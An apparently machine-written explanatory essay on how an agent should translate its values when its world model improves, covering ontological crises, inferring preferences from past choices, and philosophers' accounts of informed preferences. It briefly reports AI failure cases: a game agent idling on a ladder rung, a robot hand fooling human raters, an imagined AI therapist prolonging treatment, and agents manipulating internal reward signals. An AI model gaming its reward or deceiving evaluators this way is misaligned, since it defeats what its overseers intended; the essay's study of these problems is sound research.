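# Whether to keep or correct preferences based on false beliefs when an agent's world model improves

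## How a change of world model exposes preferences that rested on mistakes

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options based on its beliefs and values, such as a person or a robot that picks its own route across a room. The agent's beliefs form a world model, its account of what exists and how things behave. This model improves when, for example, a traveller learns that a bridge is out or a chemist learns that atoms have parts. If the agent stated its values in terms that belong to the old model, it must restate them so that they apply to the states the new model describes, a process called value translation.

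When an agent's values are translated into a new world model, one proposed check for errors is whether the translated values reproduce the rankings the agent made before. But some of those rankings rested on factual mistakes, and it is far from clear that a good translation should preserve them.

AI researchers also use the phrase "world model", which can mean either an agent's subjective model or the true dynamics of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a paper on what an observer can recover from an agent's behaviour, distinguishes the two. Value translation concerns the subjective model, which the agent acts on even when it is false.

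### What Fred wants and what Fred picks

The usual way to write down an agent's values is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers. The expected number, or expected utility, of an option is an average over its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that option:

$$EU(\text{option}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P(\text{outcome, given the option}) \times U(\text{outcome})$$

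The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker values getting wet at 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 5, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the values were instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4. So a translation that kept only the order of an agent's outcomes, and not how much better one is than another, could change what the agent does.

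Most of the dispute depends on distinguishing two rankings. An option ranking orders the things the agent can choose, and it depends on both beliefs and values. An outcome ranking orders results described fully enough that no relevant fact is left to belief. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same distinction in his 1954 theory of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), outcomes in that theory are the objects of desire, and states of the world are the objects of belief.

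In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred may take one of two boxes, A or B. He wants a diamond, which is in exactly one of them, and he guesses that it is in A. Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and values a diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0. The diamond is in fact in B, and Fred eventually finds this out.

| | Fred's old beliefs | Fred's new beliefs |
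|---|---|---|
| Probability that the diamond is in A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected utility of taking A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected utility of taking B | 0.2 | 1 |
| Option ranking | A above B | B above A |
| Outcome ranking | diamond above empty box | diamond above empty box |

Fred's ranking of the options reversed, but his ranking of the outcomes did not change. His preference for box A was a belief-dependent preference, meaning that he held it only because of a factual belief and a change in that belief could reverse it. A basic preference is one that no revision of factual belief would reverse. Preferring a diamond to an empty box looks like a basic preference, but only if the description of the outcome is complete. If Fred means to sell the diamond, his preference also depends on a belief about the diamond market, and he could lose the preference if he learns that the market has collapsed.

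Savage's theory also requires outcomes to be specific in every way that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough, because its value depends on the weather. "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather" is better, but it must be divided further if it matters who shares the drink. Suppose, then, that Fred wants the diamond for itself and that nothing else about it matters to him.

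### When the old terms stop applying

Fred's model contains boxes and a diamond both before and after his discovery, but other discoveries change the kinds of objects a model contains. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats everyday objects as basic, and its utility function takes a list of those objects as input. A prankster then upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but it contains only particles, not coins. Without any household objects as input, the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

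An agent has an ontological crisis when its values refer to states or objects in its old world model that its new model no longer uses. The term comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where "ontology" means roughly "world model". His first example is an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function does too. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may contain no reference to them. The agent still has a goal in some sense, but it cannot use that goal to compare one quantum state with another.

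Defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the problem, since these stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy that it may learn to manipulate. Fred would object for the same reason to a device that made him see a diamond in an empty box.

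People seem to get by without fully translating their values into the terms of physics. Wei Dai guesses that they keep their everyday model and their values as they are and use physics only when some narrow question needs it. For example, a person can take an aspirin without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. Wei Dai doubts that this can last in a future where minds can be copied or merged, because the everyday model doesn't cover such minds.

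### The corridor that was longer than expected

A crisis can also be very small. In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to step past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

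With the places numbered from the left, "the right end" and "the fourth place" describe the same spot in the old model. A utility function that gives 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else is therefore the same as one that gives 1 to the fourth place and 0 to everywhere else, and any ranking the agent made under the old model fits both descriptions. In the new model the right end is the fifth place, so the two descriptions give different utility functions, and the agent has to choose between them.

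De Blanc finds it most intuitively plausible that the agent should go to the right end. He allows that it might instead go to the spot one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected, but he calls this "stretching plausibility a bit" and finds any other answer counterintuitive. He also offers a mechanical method, which he describes as ad hoc. It searches for the correspondence between the two models' states that lets each model predict the other as well as possible. In the best of ten runs, the result matched his intuition, with full utility for the right end and none for the other places.

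That result modestly supports the intuitive reading. The agent in this example can see when it is at the right end in both the old model and the new one, so the method can match on that observation. An agent that could only count its steps from the left wall would provide less information for matching.

In the corridor example, it can also be hard to tell which preference rested on the mistake. If the agent cared about the end, its preference for the fourth place was belief-dependent, because the agent held it only from thinking the corridor stopped there. If the agent cared about the fourth place itself, its preference for the end was belief-dependent.

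### Errors about where, what and whether

Fred and the corridor agent were wrong in different ways. An agent can be wrong about where a thing it wants is, what the thing is like, or whether it exists at all, and each kind of error makes a different step of translating the agent's preferences into the new world model difficult.

Fred was wrong about where the diamond was, but his old model gave the true possibility a probability of 0.2, so learning the truth only moved probability from one box to the other. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for such cases, an agent that becomes certain of a claim adopts the probabilities it previously held on the supposition that the claim was true. Fred's utility function applies to the new situation unchanged, so translating it is trivial and there is no ontological crisis. The difficulty lies in checking that his translated values reproduce his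 past rankings. Once Fred knows where the diamond is, he cannot keep both his ranking of outcomes and his ranking of options, so anyone who applies this check has to say which ranking they mean.

The corridor agent's old model was wrong about the corridor. It had no fifth place, so the agent had no small probability for that place that it could increase. Decision theorists treat discovering such a possibility as a growth in awareness. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed that this growth should not change the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other writers dispute this rule. Even if the rule is right, it covers only beliefs, so it doesn't determine how much the agent should value standing in the fifth place.

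Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives a larger, hypothetical case of the same error. Programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them build a machine to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and carbon atoms are basic objects in the machine's model. The machine then finds evidence for nuclear physics. The common-sense response is to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along and to keep making diamond. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats the general rule for it as an open problem.

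Part of the difficulty is that the old values may not cover distinctions that the old model could not represent. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old model had only one kind of carbon, so the machine never had reason to prefer one over the other, and it is unclear whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, for people who had only ever applied the idea of a person to whole human minds and who then learn that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Learning more neuroscience or nuclear physics will not settle these questions, so whoever translates the old values into the new model has to make a value judgement.

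Refusing to translate preferences into a new world model can also cause problems. Arbital describes a version of the diamond machine that can consider only universes of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it settles on the simplest such universe that fits them. That universe contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the machine's camera sees. The machine then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

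If a preference is about something that turns out not to exist, the new world model has nothing to translate it into. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that a utility function may specify something that matches no variable in the model the agent learns. His example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find John Smith in its model. If John Smith does not exist, the function gives 0 for every outcome and every option ties. If the agent still assigns a small probability to his existence, its choices depend entirely on that possibility, because they cannot affect its utility otherwise. Neither result looks much like a translation of the agent's original preference.

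Loss of religious faith is the usual human example, and writers disagree about how severe a crisis it is. The LessWrong wiki entry *ontological crisis* calls it a clear case, in which motives and goals suddenly become obsolete and the person has to rebuild a set of preferences. Wei Dai thinks it hardly counts as an ontological crisis, because a model containing gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter is very close to one without the gods. The second can even be treated as the first with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter replies that the severity depends on how many of the person's values relied on the missing item. Someone who derived every duty from the will of God loses the only premise for those duties, even though the model has barely changed. The reply seems right. How much the model changes is a poor guide to how much the values must change, and an existence error can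 be severe even when the two models differ by one entry.

There is no sharp line between being wrong about what a thing is and being wrong about whether it exists. The new model contains no ghosts, but a chemist who gives up caloric, the fluid that heat was thought to be, could say either that heat turned out to be something else or that caloric never existed.

### The question and four answers

An agent has replaced its old world model with a new one. Some of its past option rankings rested on factual beliefs that the new model shows to be false. Should its translated values reproduce those rankings, and if not, what should a good translation have to match instead? There are four main answers:

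- Under strict reproduction, the translated values, combined with the new beliefs, must yield the old option rankings, so Fred must still rank box A above box B.
- Under correction, the translated values must yield the agent's informed preferences, meaning what it would prefer if its relevant factual beliefs were true, and for Fred that is box B.
- Under a return to earlier values, the agent sets aside the values it came to hold through the error and translates the ones it held before, which for Fred means whatever he wanted before he formed a view about the boxes.
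- Under belief-relative reproduction, the translated values, combined with the old beliefs, must yield the old option rankings, so they must favour A for a Fred who gives it 0.8 and are free to favour B for a Fred who knows where the diamond is.

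## The case for reproducing past rankings

An agent's past choices are usually the strongest evidence of what it valued. The agent made them before anyone proposed a translation of its preferences, so nobody can adjust them to make a translation look good. Claims about what an agent would want if it knew more are easier to manipulate. Suppose an adviser tells Fred that a better-informed Fred would hand over any diamond he finds. Fred can't consult that better-informed version of himself, but he can compare the advice with years of choices in which he kept what he found.

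Requiring an agent to match the record of its past rankings also limits drift. An agent whose world model improves a hundred times will translate its values a hundred times, and slight distortions could add up to a large one. They cannot accumulate if every translation has to match the original record, not just the previous translation. The agent itself has reason to want this check, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its later self still pursues them.

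Economists and machine-learning researchers already infer preferences from records of choices, with some success. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish consumers wanted from cars while taxes on new cars were very high, then used those preferences to predict what consumers would do under tax rates that Denmark had hardly ever tried. Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. So preferences inferred from old choices can be useful in circumstances that the record does not cover. It probably helps that car buyers know what a car costs and drivers mostly know which roads are slow, whereas Fred was wrong about the location of the thing he wanted.

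Past rankings also reflect values that the agent never wrote down. Wei Dai (2019), in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, considers people who replace a mixture of habits, social roles and moral rules with one explicit decision theory, meaning a rule for turning beliefs and values into choices. Someone who identifies as an environmentalist may have values that belong to that role and don't appear in any utility function. Wei Dai is not sure it is safe to assume that the part of the mind that weighs consequences already contains all of a person's real values. A commenter thinks this assumption almost always leads to the loss of important values. Someone who translated only their explicit values might never notice the loss, but comparing their new choices with their past ones would reveal it, because they would have stopped doing things they had always done.

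### Replaying the past

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment, has proposed a way to build a translation out of the record itself. It adapts inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what an agent values from what it does. An observer starts with a description of the situations the agent can be in, the actions open to it and where each action leads. The observer then looks for a utility function that would make the recorded actions good choices. Since nobody chooses perfectly, the observer normally allows for some random error. In the version that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use, an action becomes more probable as its expected utility rises:

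$$P(\text{action}) \propto e^{\alpha \, EU(\text{action})}$$

When α is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Armstrong proposes that an agent infer its preferences from its own past behaviour when its world model changes. His example is a machine whose goal is to have as many diamonds as possible and which believes something like ancient Greek science. In practice, it gathers shiny crystals. When it learns quantum physics, its old concept of a diamond no longer fits its model of the world. Armstrong suggests that the machine replay its earlier behaviour and work out which utility function, in a quantum world, could explain that behaviour. He claims this would at least guarantee similar behaviour in similar circumstances. He sees many challenges, the main one being that a machine that understands quantum physics knows far more ways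 to affect the world and so has options it didn't have before. But he thinks these are the usual problems of inverse reinforcement learning.

A commenter replied that the proposal moves the hard part of the problem into modelling the machine's behaviour. To explain the machine's "strangely correlated errors", such a model would probably have to describe the old world model and how it relates to the machine's goals in the new one.

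For example, suppose the machine chose a shiny piece of quartz over a dull, uncut diamond ten times out of ten. If a diamond is worth 1, quartz is worth 0 and α is 3, the machine would choose quartz by random error about 5 percent of the time, and ten times in a row less than once in a trillion. So the machine almost certainly either values quartz or thought the quartz was diamond. An observer who leaves out the machine's old beliefs has to conclude that it values quartz, and will produce a utility function that rewards quartz.

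Armstrong's guarantee has the same weakness. The machine can now tell quartz from diamond, so doing what it did before in similar circumstances would mean picking up quartz on purpose.

The replay should work better when the model has changed only a little. In a later interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong puts changes of ontology at one end of a continuum of model changes. He says an old concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several. When there are several, the record may fit them all equally well, as the agent's earlier behaviour in the corridor example fitted both "the right end" and "the fourth place".

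Another commenter on Wei Dai's post suggests a looser standard, under which the agent only has to approximate its old actions. The agent lists scenarios and weights each by importance. For each scenario, it compares the actions recommended by its current decision theory and a candidate replacement, then calculates a loss. The loss is greater if the new action is certainly wrong or very wrong under the current theory. The agent switches when a gain in simplicity makes up for the weighted average loss. The commenter thinks this could also resolve an ontological crisis, since the agent could look for a simple decision theory in its new ontology that approximates its actions under the old one.

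This method makes it easy to give up preferences that the agent was unsure about, which seems right. But it also makes confident mistakes the hardest to correct. One natural way to measure the loss from switching to box B is by the expected utility Fred would give up according to his old view. If he gave box A a probability of 0.51, the loss is 0.02. At 0.8 it is 0.6, and at 0.99 it is 0.98, regardless of where the diamond actually is.

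Steinhardt and Evans describe a further risk of approximation in a discussion of how inverse reinforcement learning goes wrong. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days, but fails on the day that mattered to them. An agent that traded accuracy for simplicity might well choose this model because it is simpler than one that includes the goal. The commenter's weights could prevent this, but only if whoever sets them already knows that day 100 is special.

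### What each kind of reproduction requires of Fred

Fred's two boxes are the simplest example of the problem with the quartz. Let x be the utility of getting the diamond and y the utility of an empty box. Fred's record contains one ranking, box A above box B. Strict reproduction tests whether his translated values give that ranking under his new beliefs, and belief-relative reproduction tests whether they do under his old ones.

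| | Strict reproduction | Belief-relative reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the diamond is in A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of taking A | y | 0.8x + 0.2y |
| Expected utility of taking B | x | 0.2x + 0.8y |
| Condition for ranking A above B | y > x | x > y |

Under strict reproduction, Fred has to prefer an empty box to a diamond, so he would turn down a diamond offered to him in an open hand. He was only wrong about a location, but the translation turns that mistake into a value.

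The translation could avoid this by giving Fred a liking for box A as such. If that liking is worth an amount a, he ranks A above B when a > x − y. With a diamond worth 1 and an empty box worth 0, a must exceed 1, so Fred would care more about taking box A than about the diamond he hoped to find in it. If his record also shows him accepting a diamond he could plainly see, strict reproduction rules out y > x, and only a liking of this sort can reproduce both choices. Other mistakes in the record will require other likings, perhaps for a particular shop or road, so his errors will become part of his values.

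Belief-relative reproduction gives the sensible result. It requires

$$0.8x + 0.2y > 0.2x + 0.8y$$

and subtracting 0.2x + 0.2y from both sides leaves 0.6x > 0.6y, so x > y. Fred prefers a diamond to an empty box. When he combines that preference with what he now knows, he goes to box B. The old beliefs serve only to interpret the record, whereas Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, has proposed that an agent act on them.

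People who care about the record for the reasons at the start of this section lose little by choosing the belief-relative form, because the record is still fixed and the translation still has to match it. Fred's adviser still can't justify the claim that Fred wanted to give diamonds away, because even given Fred's old beliefs, that wish doesn't fit the choices in which he kept them. But the translator also needs an account of what Fred believed at the time, and an adviser who could not tamper with Fred's choices could still get that account wrong or lie about it.

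Researchers who infer people's preferences from their behaviour face the same problem. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective might believe that it works, might have picked up the wrong pill or might want the side effects. The choice is consistent with all three explanations, but each suggests different preferences.

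Marklund and Van Roy (2024) analyze this problem formally in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, and therefore prefers a short path to the left edge over a longer path that makes real progress. One existing method scores each step of a path by how good the action was compared with the best one available, and it relies on the person judging this correctly. An observer who uses this method, knows that the grid does not wrap around, and assumes that the person knows it too will strictly reproduce the person's ranking by wrongly inferring a large reward at the left edge.

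Marklund and Van Roy score a path in a different way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here r is the reward the person attaches to each step, and V is the person's estimate, which may be false, of how much reward will follow from the path's endpoint. The left edge gets a high V because the person thinks it is close to the treasure, but the reward itself remains attached to the treasure.

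There is a proof that if a reward function and an estimate together fit all of a person's preferences between paths, the reward function captures what the person wants, even if the estimate is wrong. The proof assumes that the person ranks paths by the futures they imagine will follow. It also assumes that in those imagined futures the starting point makes no difference in the long run, which would not fit someone who fears a loss they could never recover from.

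This result strongly supports the belief-relative approach where the assumptions hold. The observer doesn't need to be told what the person believes, because the fitting produces the estimate V. But the theorem requires the person's preferences between paths of every kind, and Fred has made only one choice.

### Means recorded as ends

Turning a mistake into a value can do severe harm, even if the agent just carries on as before. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that valuing a means as an end can be this harmful even when the agent was right about how to get what it wanted.

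In one example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. But she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In that case, if she likes ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

In their model, each state has a reward r, which is how good it is in itself, and a value V\*, which is how much reward an agent acting optimally can expect from there on, compared with the long-run average. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling, it is a mixture of them:

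$$\hat{r} = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the learned function treats a state as good in itself purely because of what it leads to.

Their main example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. Leaving takes it to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where the reward is a large number M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

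With M = 200 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 199, just under 2 per step. If the learned reward function gives the stepping stone 10 (a twentieth of the reward for the goal) instead of −1, a full round earns about 2 per step by that function, but standing on the stepping stone earns 10 per step. So the agent stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

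Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a common way of learning from human choices can produce complete conflation. The method assumes that people who compare two clips of behaviour consider only the reward within each clip. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and the clips are one step long, the method learns V\* in place of r. With longer clips, it learns a combination of the two.

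Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent needed to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high as it moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of human therapists. A human therapist may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, as a step towards resisting it for longer. An AI that had learned to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake might repeat it endlessly and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming.

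This failure is likely when the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily return to states that lead to high reward and have little themselves. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. Strict reproduction may still do worse than their theorems suggest, because V\* describes someone with true beliefs. The stepping stone does lead to the goal, whereas Box A does not lead to the diamond, so a translation that records Box A as an end preserves a means that never worked.

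### What belief-relative reproduction leaves open

Belief-relative reproduction works for Fred partly because his new model can describe his old beliefs. This is harder for Armstrong's machine, which has to describe its old concept of a diamond in its new model before it can interpret its record.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study when this kind of description is good enough. They ask how an AI system should learn from a person who misjudges what it did. In an experiment by Amodei and colleagues (2017), a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that knew what these people believed could interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

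Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand grasps the ball", and suppose that the person attaches a fixed reward to each feature. The person's feedback and the behaviour's true worth use the same rewards but different feature strengths:

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_{\text{features}} \text{believed strength} \times \text{reward}$$

$$\text{true worth} = \sum_{\text{features}} \text{actual strength} \times \text{reward}$$

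Fitting the rewards to the feedback is belief-relative reproduction in another form. The system can then apply those rewards to what really happened.

This recovers the true worth of every possible behaviour only if the person's beliefs have varied enough. If the people watching the robot had believed that the hand grasped the ball whenever a light was on and at no other time, their approval would not show whether they cared about the ball or the light. The system also needs features that a linear map can translate into the person's, in agreement with what the person believed, though it does not need the person's exact features. So someone still has to connect the old concepts to the new ones, as the commenter told Armstrong. Lang and Forré propose building the connection from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave the experiments to future work.

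Preferences based on a belief in something that does not exist can sometimes still be interpreted in a new world model. If a woman stayed out of her attic because she believed in a ghost, her new model needs only a description of what she thought the ghost would do to her. Her avoidance of the attic then shows that she wanted to avoid being hurt. A man who wanted to please a god for the god's own sake is a harder case, because describing his old belief does not give his new model anything that would satisfy the wish.

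A long record of choices is also hard to interpret, because the agent's beliefs changed many times and a translator has to interpret each choice using the beliefs the agent held at that moment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how an observer can infer what an agent wants while the agent is still learning how to get it. The paper proves that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

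Even with Fred's old beliefs described perfectly, a liking for box A as such would also pass the test. If that liking is again worth a, belief-relative reproduction requires only that

$$0.6(x - y) + a > 0$$

Different preferences can satisfy this requirement, because they would all have led Fred to choose box A under his old beliefs. He might want the diamond and have no feelings about boxes. He might be indifferent to diamonds and slightly fond of box A, or he might even dislike diamonds but be fond enough of box A to choose it anyway. When he learns that the diamond is in box B, he switches to B in the first case and stays with A in the other two.

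Evans and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they inferred beliefs and preferences together. In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. The person may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop. The route is good evidence that they like noodles if they strongly believed the noodle shop was open, but no evidence about noodles if they did not.

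Observing more of Fred's choices would help. If he takes box B the next time he thinks it holds a diamond, a strong liking for box A becomes a poor explanation of his choices. But this inference assumes that Fred chooses sensibly given his beliefs. Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that an observer who does not know how rational an agent is cannot determine its preferences from its behaviour alone.

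## The case for correcting rankings by what the agent would want if informed

Suppose Fred's record is long enough to show that he took box A for the diamond. On the correction view, we then have no further reason to preserve his old ranking of the boxes when we translate his values. Philosophers argued for something like this long before anyone asked how to carry values from one world model to another, though they were mostly asking what is good for a person or what a person has reason to do.

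### A disappointing fruit and a glass of petrol

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a passion (roughly, any desire or emotion) cannot conflict with the truth, because it does not represent anything. A passion can be unreasonable only when it is accompanied by a false judgement. Someone may fear something that does not exist, like the woman who stayed out of her attic because of a ghost, or choose means that will not achieve their end, like Fred. Hume adds that even then, strictly speaking, only the judgement is unreasonable.

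Hume imagines longing for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. Once someone convinces him that it doesn't, the longing stops. In the same way, if he wills an action only as a means to a goal, he becomes indifferent to the action once he finds that it doesn't achieve the goal.

This limits correction to preferences that rest on false beliefs. Hume thinks the facts cannot count against any other preference, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. So nobody can use this kind of correction to give an agent better values while claiming only to give it better information.

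Hume is less convincing when he says that passions give way as soon as a person sees the mistake. Someone who learns that the fruit is bland may still reach for it out of habit. But the correction view requires only that the preference has lost its support, not that the craving has gone away.

In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. It seems natural to say that he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and only thinks he does. Yet if he drinks it, his desire and his belief explain the act just as they would if the belief were true.

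Williams concludes that a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think the action will help satisfy it. The petrol case fits either description. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he mistakes petrol for gin, and he is wrong to think that drinking it will satisfy his desire for gin, which doesn't depend on the mistake. Williams also allows that a man who drank the petrol would be acting rationally relative to his false belief.

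The two descriptions of the man's desire correspond to an option ranking and an outcome ranking. As with Fred's record, the man's false belief helps an observer work out what he likes, but should not then affect what the observer pours him.

### True preferences and better-informed selves

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for them. To allow for people wanting things that are bad for them, he distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any based on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and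 were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

Only the demand for facts concerns false beliefs. Fred may have been perfectly calm and logical when he picked the wrong box.

In his later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi calls true preferences "informed" and gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron believes the best is medicine B, which would do almost nothing for him. Harsanyi says that Ron actually prefers B but that his informed preference is for A. Nobody can observe that informed preference directly. It is a theoretical construct, inferred from what Ron wants and what the medicines do.

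Giving a person information can also change what they want in ways that don't correct a mistake. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, points out that a fully informed person would presumably not want to learn anything more, though the actual person might need to. He therefore separates the adviser from the person advised. The adviser, A+, is person A given complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's circumstances.

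Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but might still want him to drink them. Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but happens to want clear liquids. When each drinks what he wants, Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless. Railton takes this difference as evidence that an informed preference is more than a definition, since it helps explain why one traveller ends up better off than the other when both act on their wants.

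Harsanyi has another way of dealing with changed tastes, which is to describe outcomes in every respect that matters, as Savage requires. The philosopher James Griffin objected that a person who would love caviar after training their palate gains nothing from being given some now. Harsanyi replies that the person's informed preference is for eating caviar with a trained palate, not with an untrained one, so the case is only an apparent counterexample.

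Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports an argument by David Sobel and Connie Rosati that nobody could be fully informed in the sense Railton's account requires, and Zhuang (2025) argues that the account either has trouble giving people a reason to care about what it recommends or is circular. These objections matter much less in Fred's case, because he was missing only one fact. Railton observes that people have fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change after a limited change in belief. For example, we can be confident that Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving for milk if he learned what it would do to him, without having to settle what Lonnie-Plus would want.

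### The argument and its weak points

These writers give versions of a short argument:

1. The agent wanted the option for a feature that it believed the option had.
2. The option lacks that feature.
3. So satisfying the ranking does not give the agent what it wanted.

Harsanyi's account of how people form preferences supports the claim about features. He says that when people think before preferring one thing to another, they rely on factual assumptions about the desirable attributes of each. For example, someone might choose a concert because they expect better music and expect to meet their friends there. Their attitudes determine how much the music and the friends matter to them, but whether the friends will be there is a question of fact.

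But Harsanyi also describes preferences that people form with little or no thought. A person may resent a stranger whose accent resembles a bad teacher's, even though they have no false belief about the stranger to correct. People also come to value things for their own sake that they first wanted as means. Harsanyi's example is an engineering student who takes up mathematics because engineers need it and becomes interested in the subject itself. If he later learned that engineers hardly use mathematics, he would lose his original reason for studying it but still want to continue. So an agent can first want an option for a feature it mistakenly believes the option has, and no longer want it for that reason by the time the mistake is discovered.

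People often want something for more than one reason, too. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. He uses the case to show that people can get what they want without benefiting from it. Presumably, though, she wants him as well as a happy marriage, and he is still the person she fell in love with. Whether learning the truth would reverse her preference depends on how much of it rested on the hope of happiness.

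The claim that the option lacks the feature is only as reliable as the agent's new world model. If a dishonest witness persuades Fred that the diamond is in B when it was in A all along, Fred will "correct" a ranking that was right. This is a reason to keep the original record after a correction, so that the agent can reinterpret it if its model changes again.

In Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. They are right about how the pie tastes but unaware that it would harm them. The argument for correcting rankings therefore has to cover features the agent didn't know about as well as those it wrongly expected.

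The standard response to such cases is that a person's good consists in getting what they would want if informed. Heathwood thinks this is unnecessary. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the person, because they want it so much, but bad for them overall, because being ill will frustrate many of their other desires. That seems a fair description of the pie case, but it doesn't explain the box A case. Heathwood also discusses someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good, but then has to cancel the trip. The snow falls and does them no good. Fred wanted box A only as a means, so an empty box A does him no good either, even on a theory that doesn't correct people's uninformed desires.

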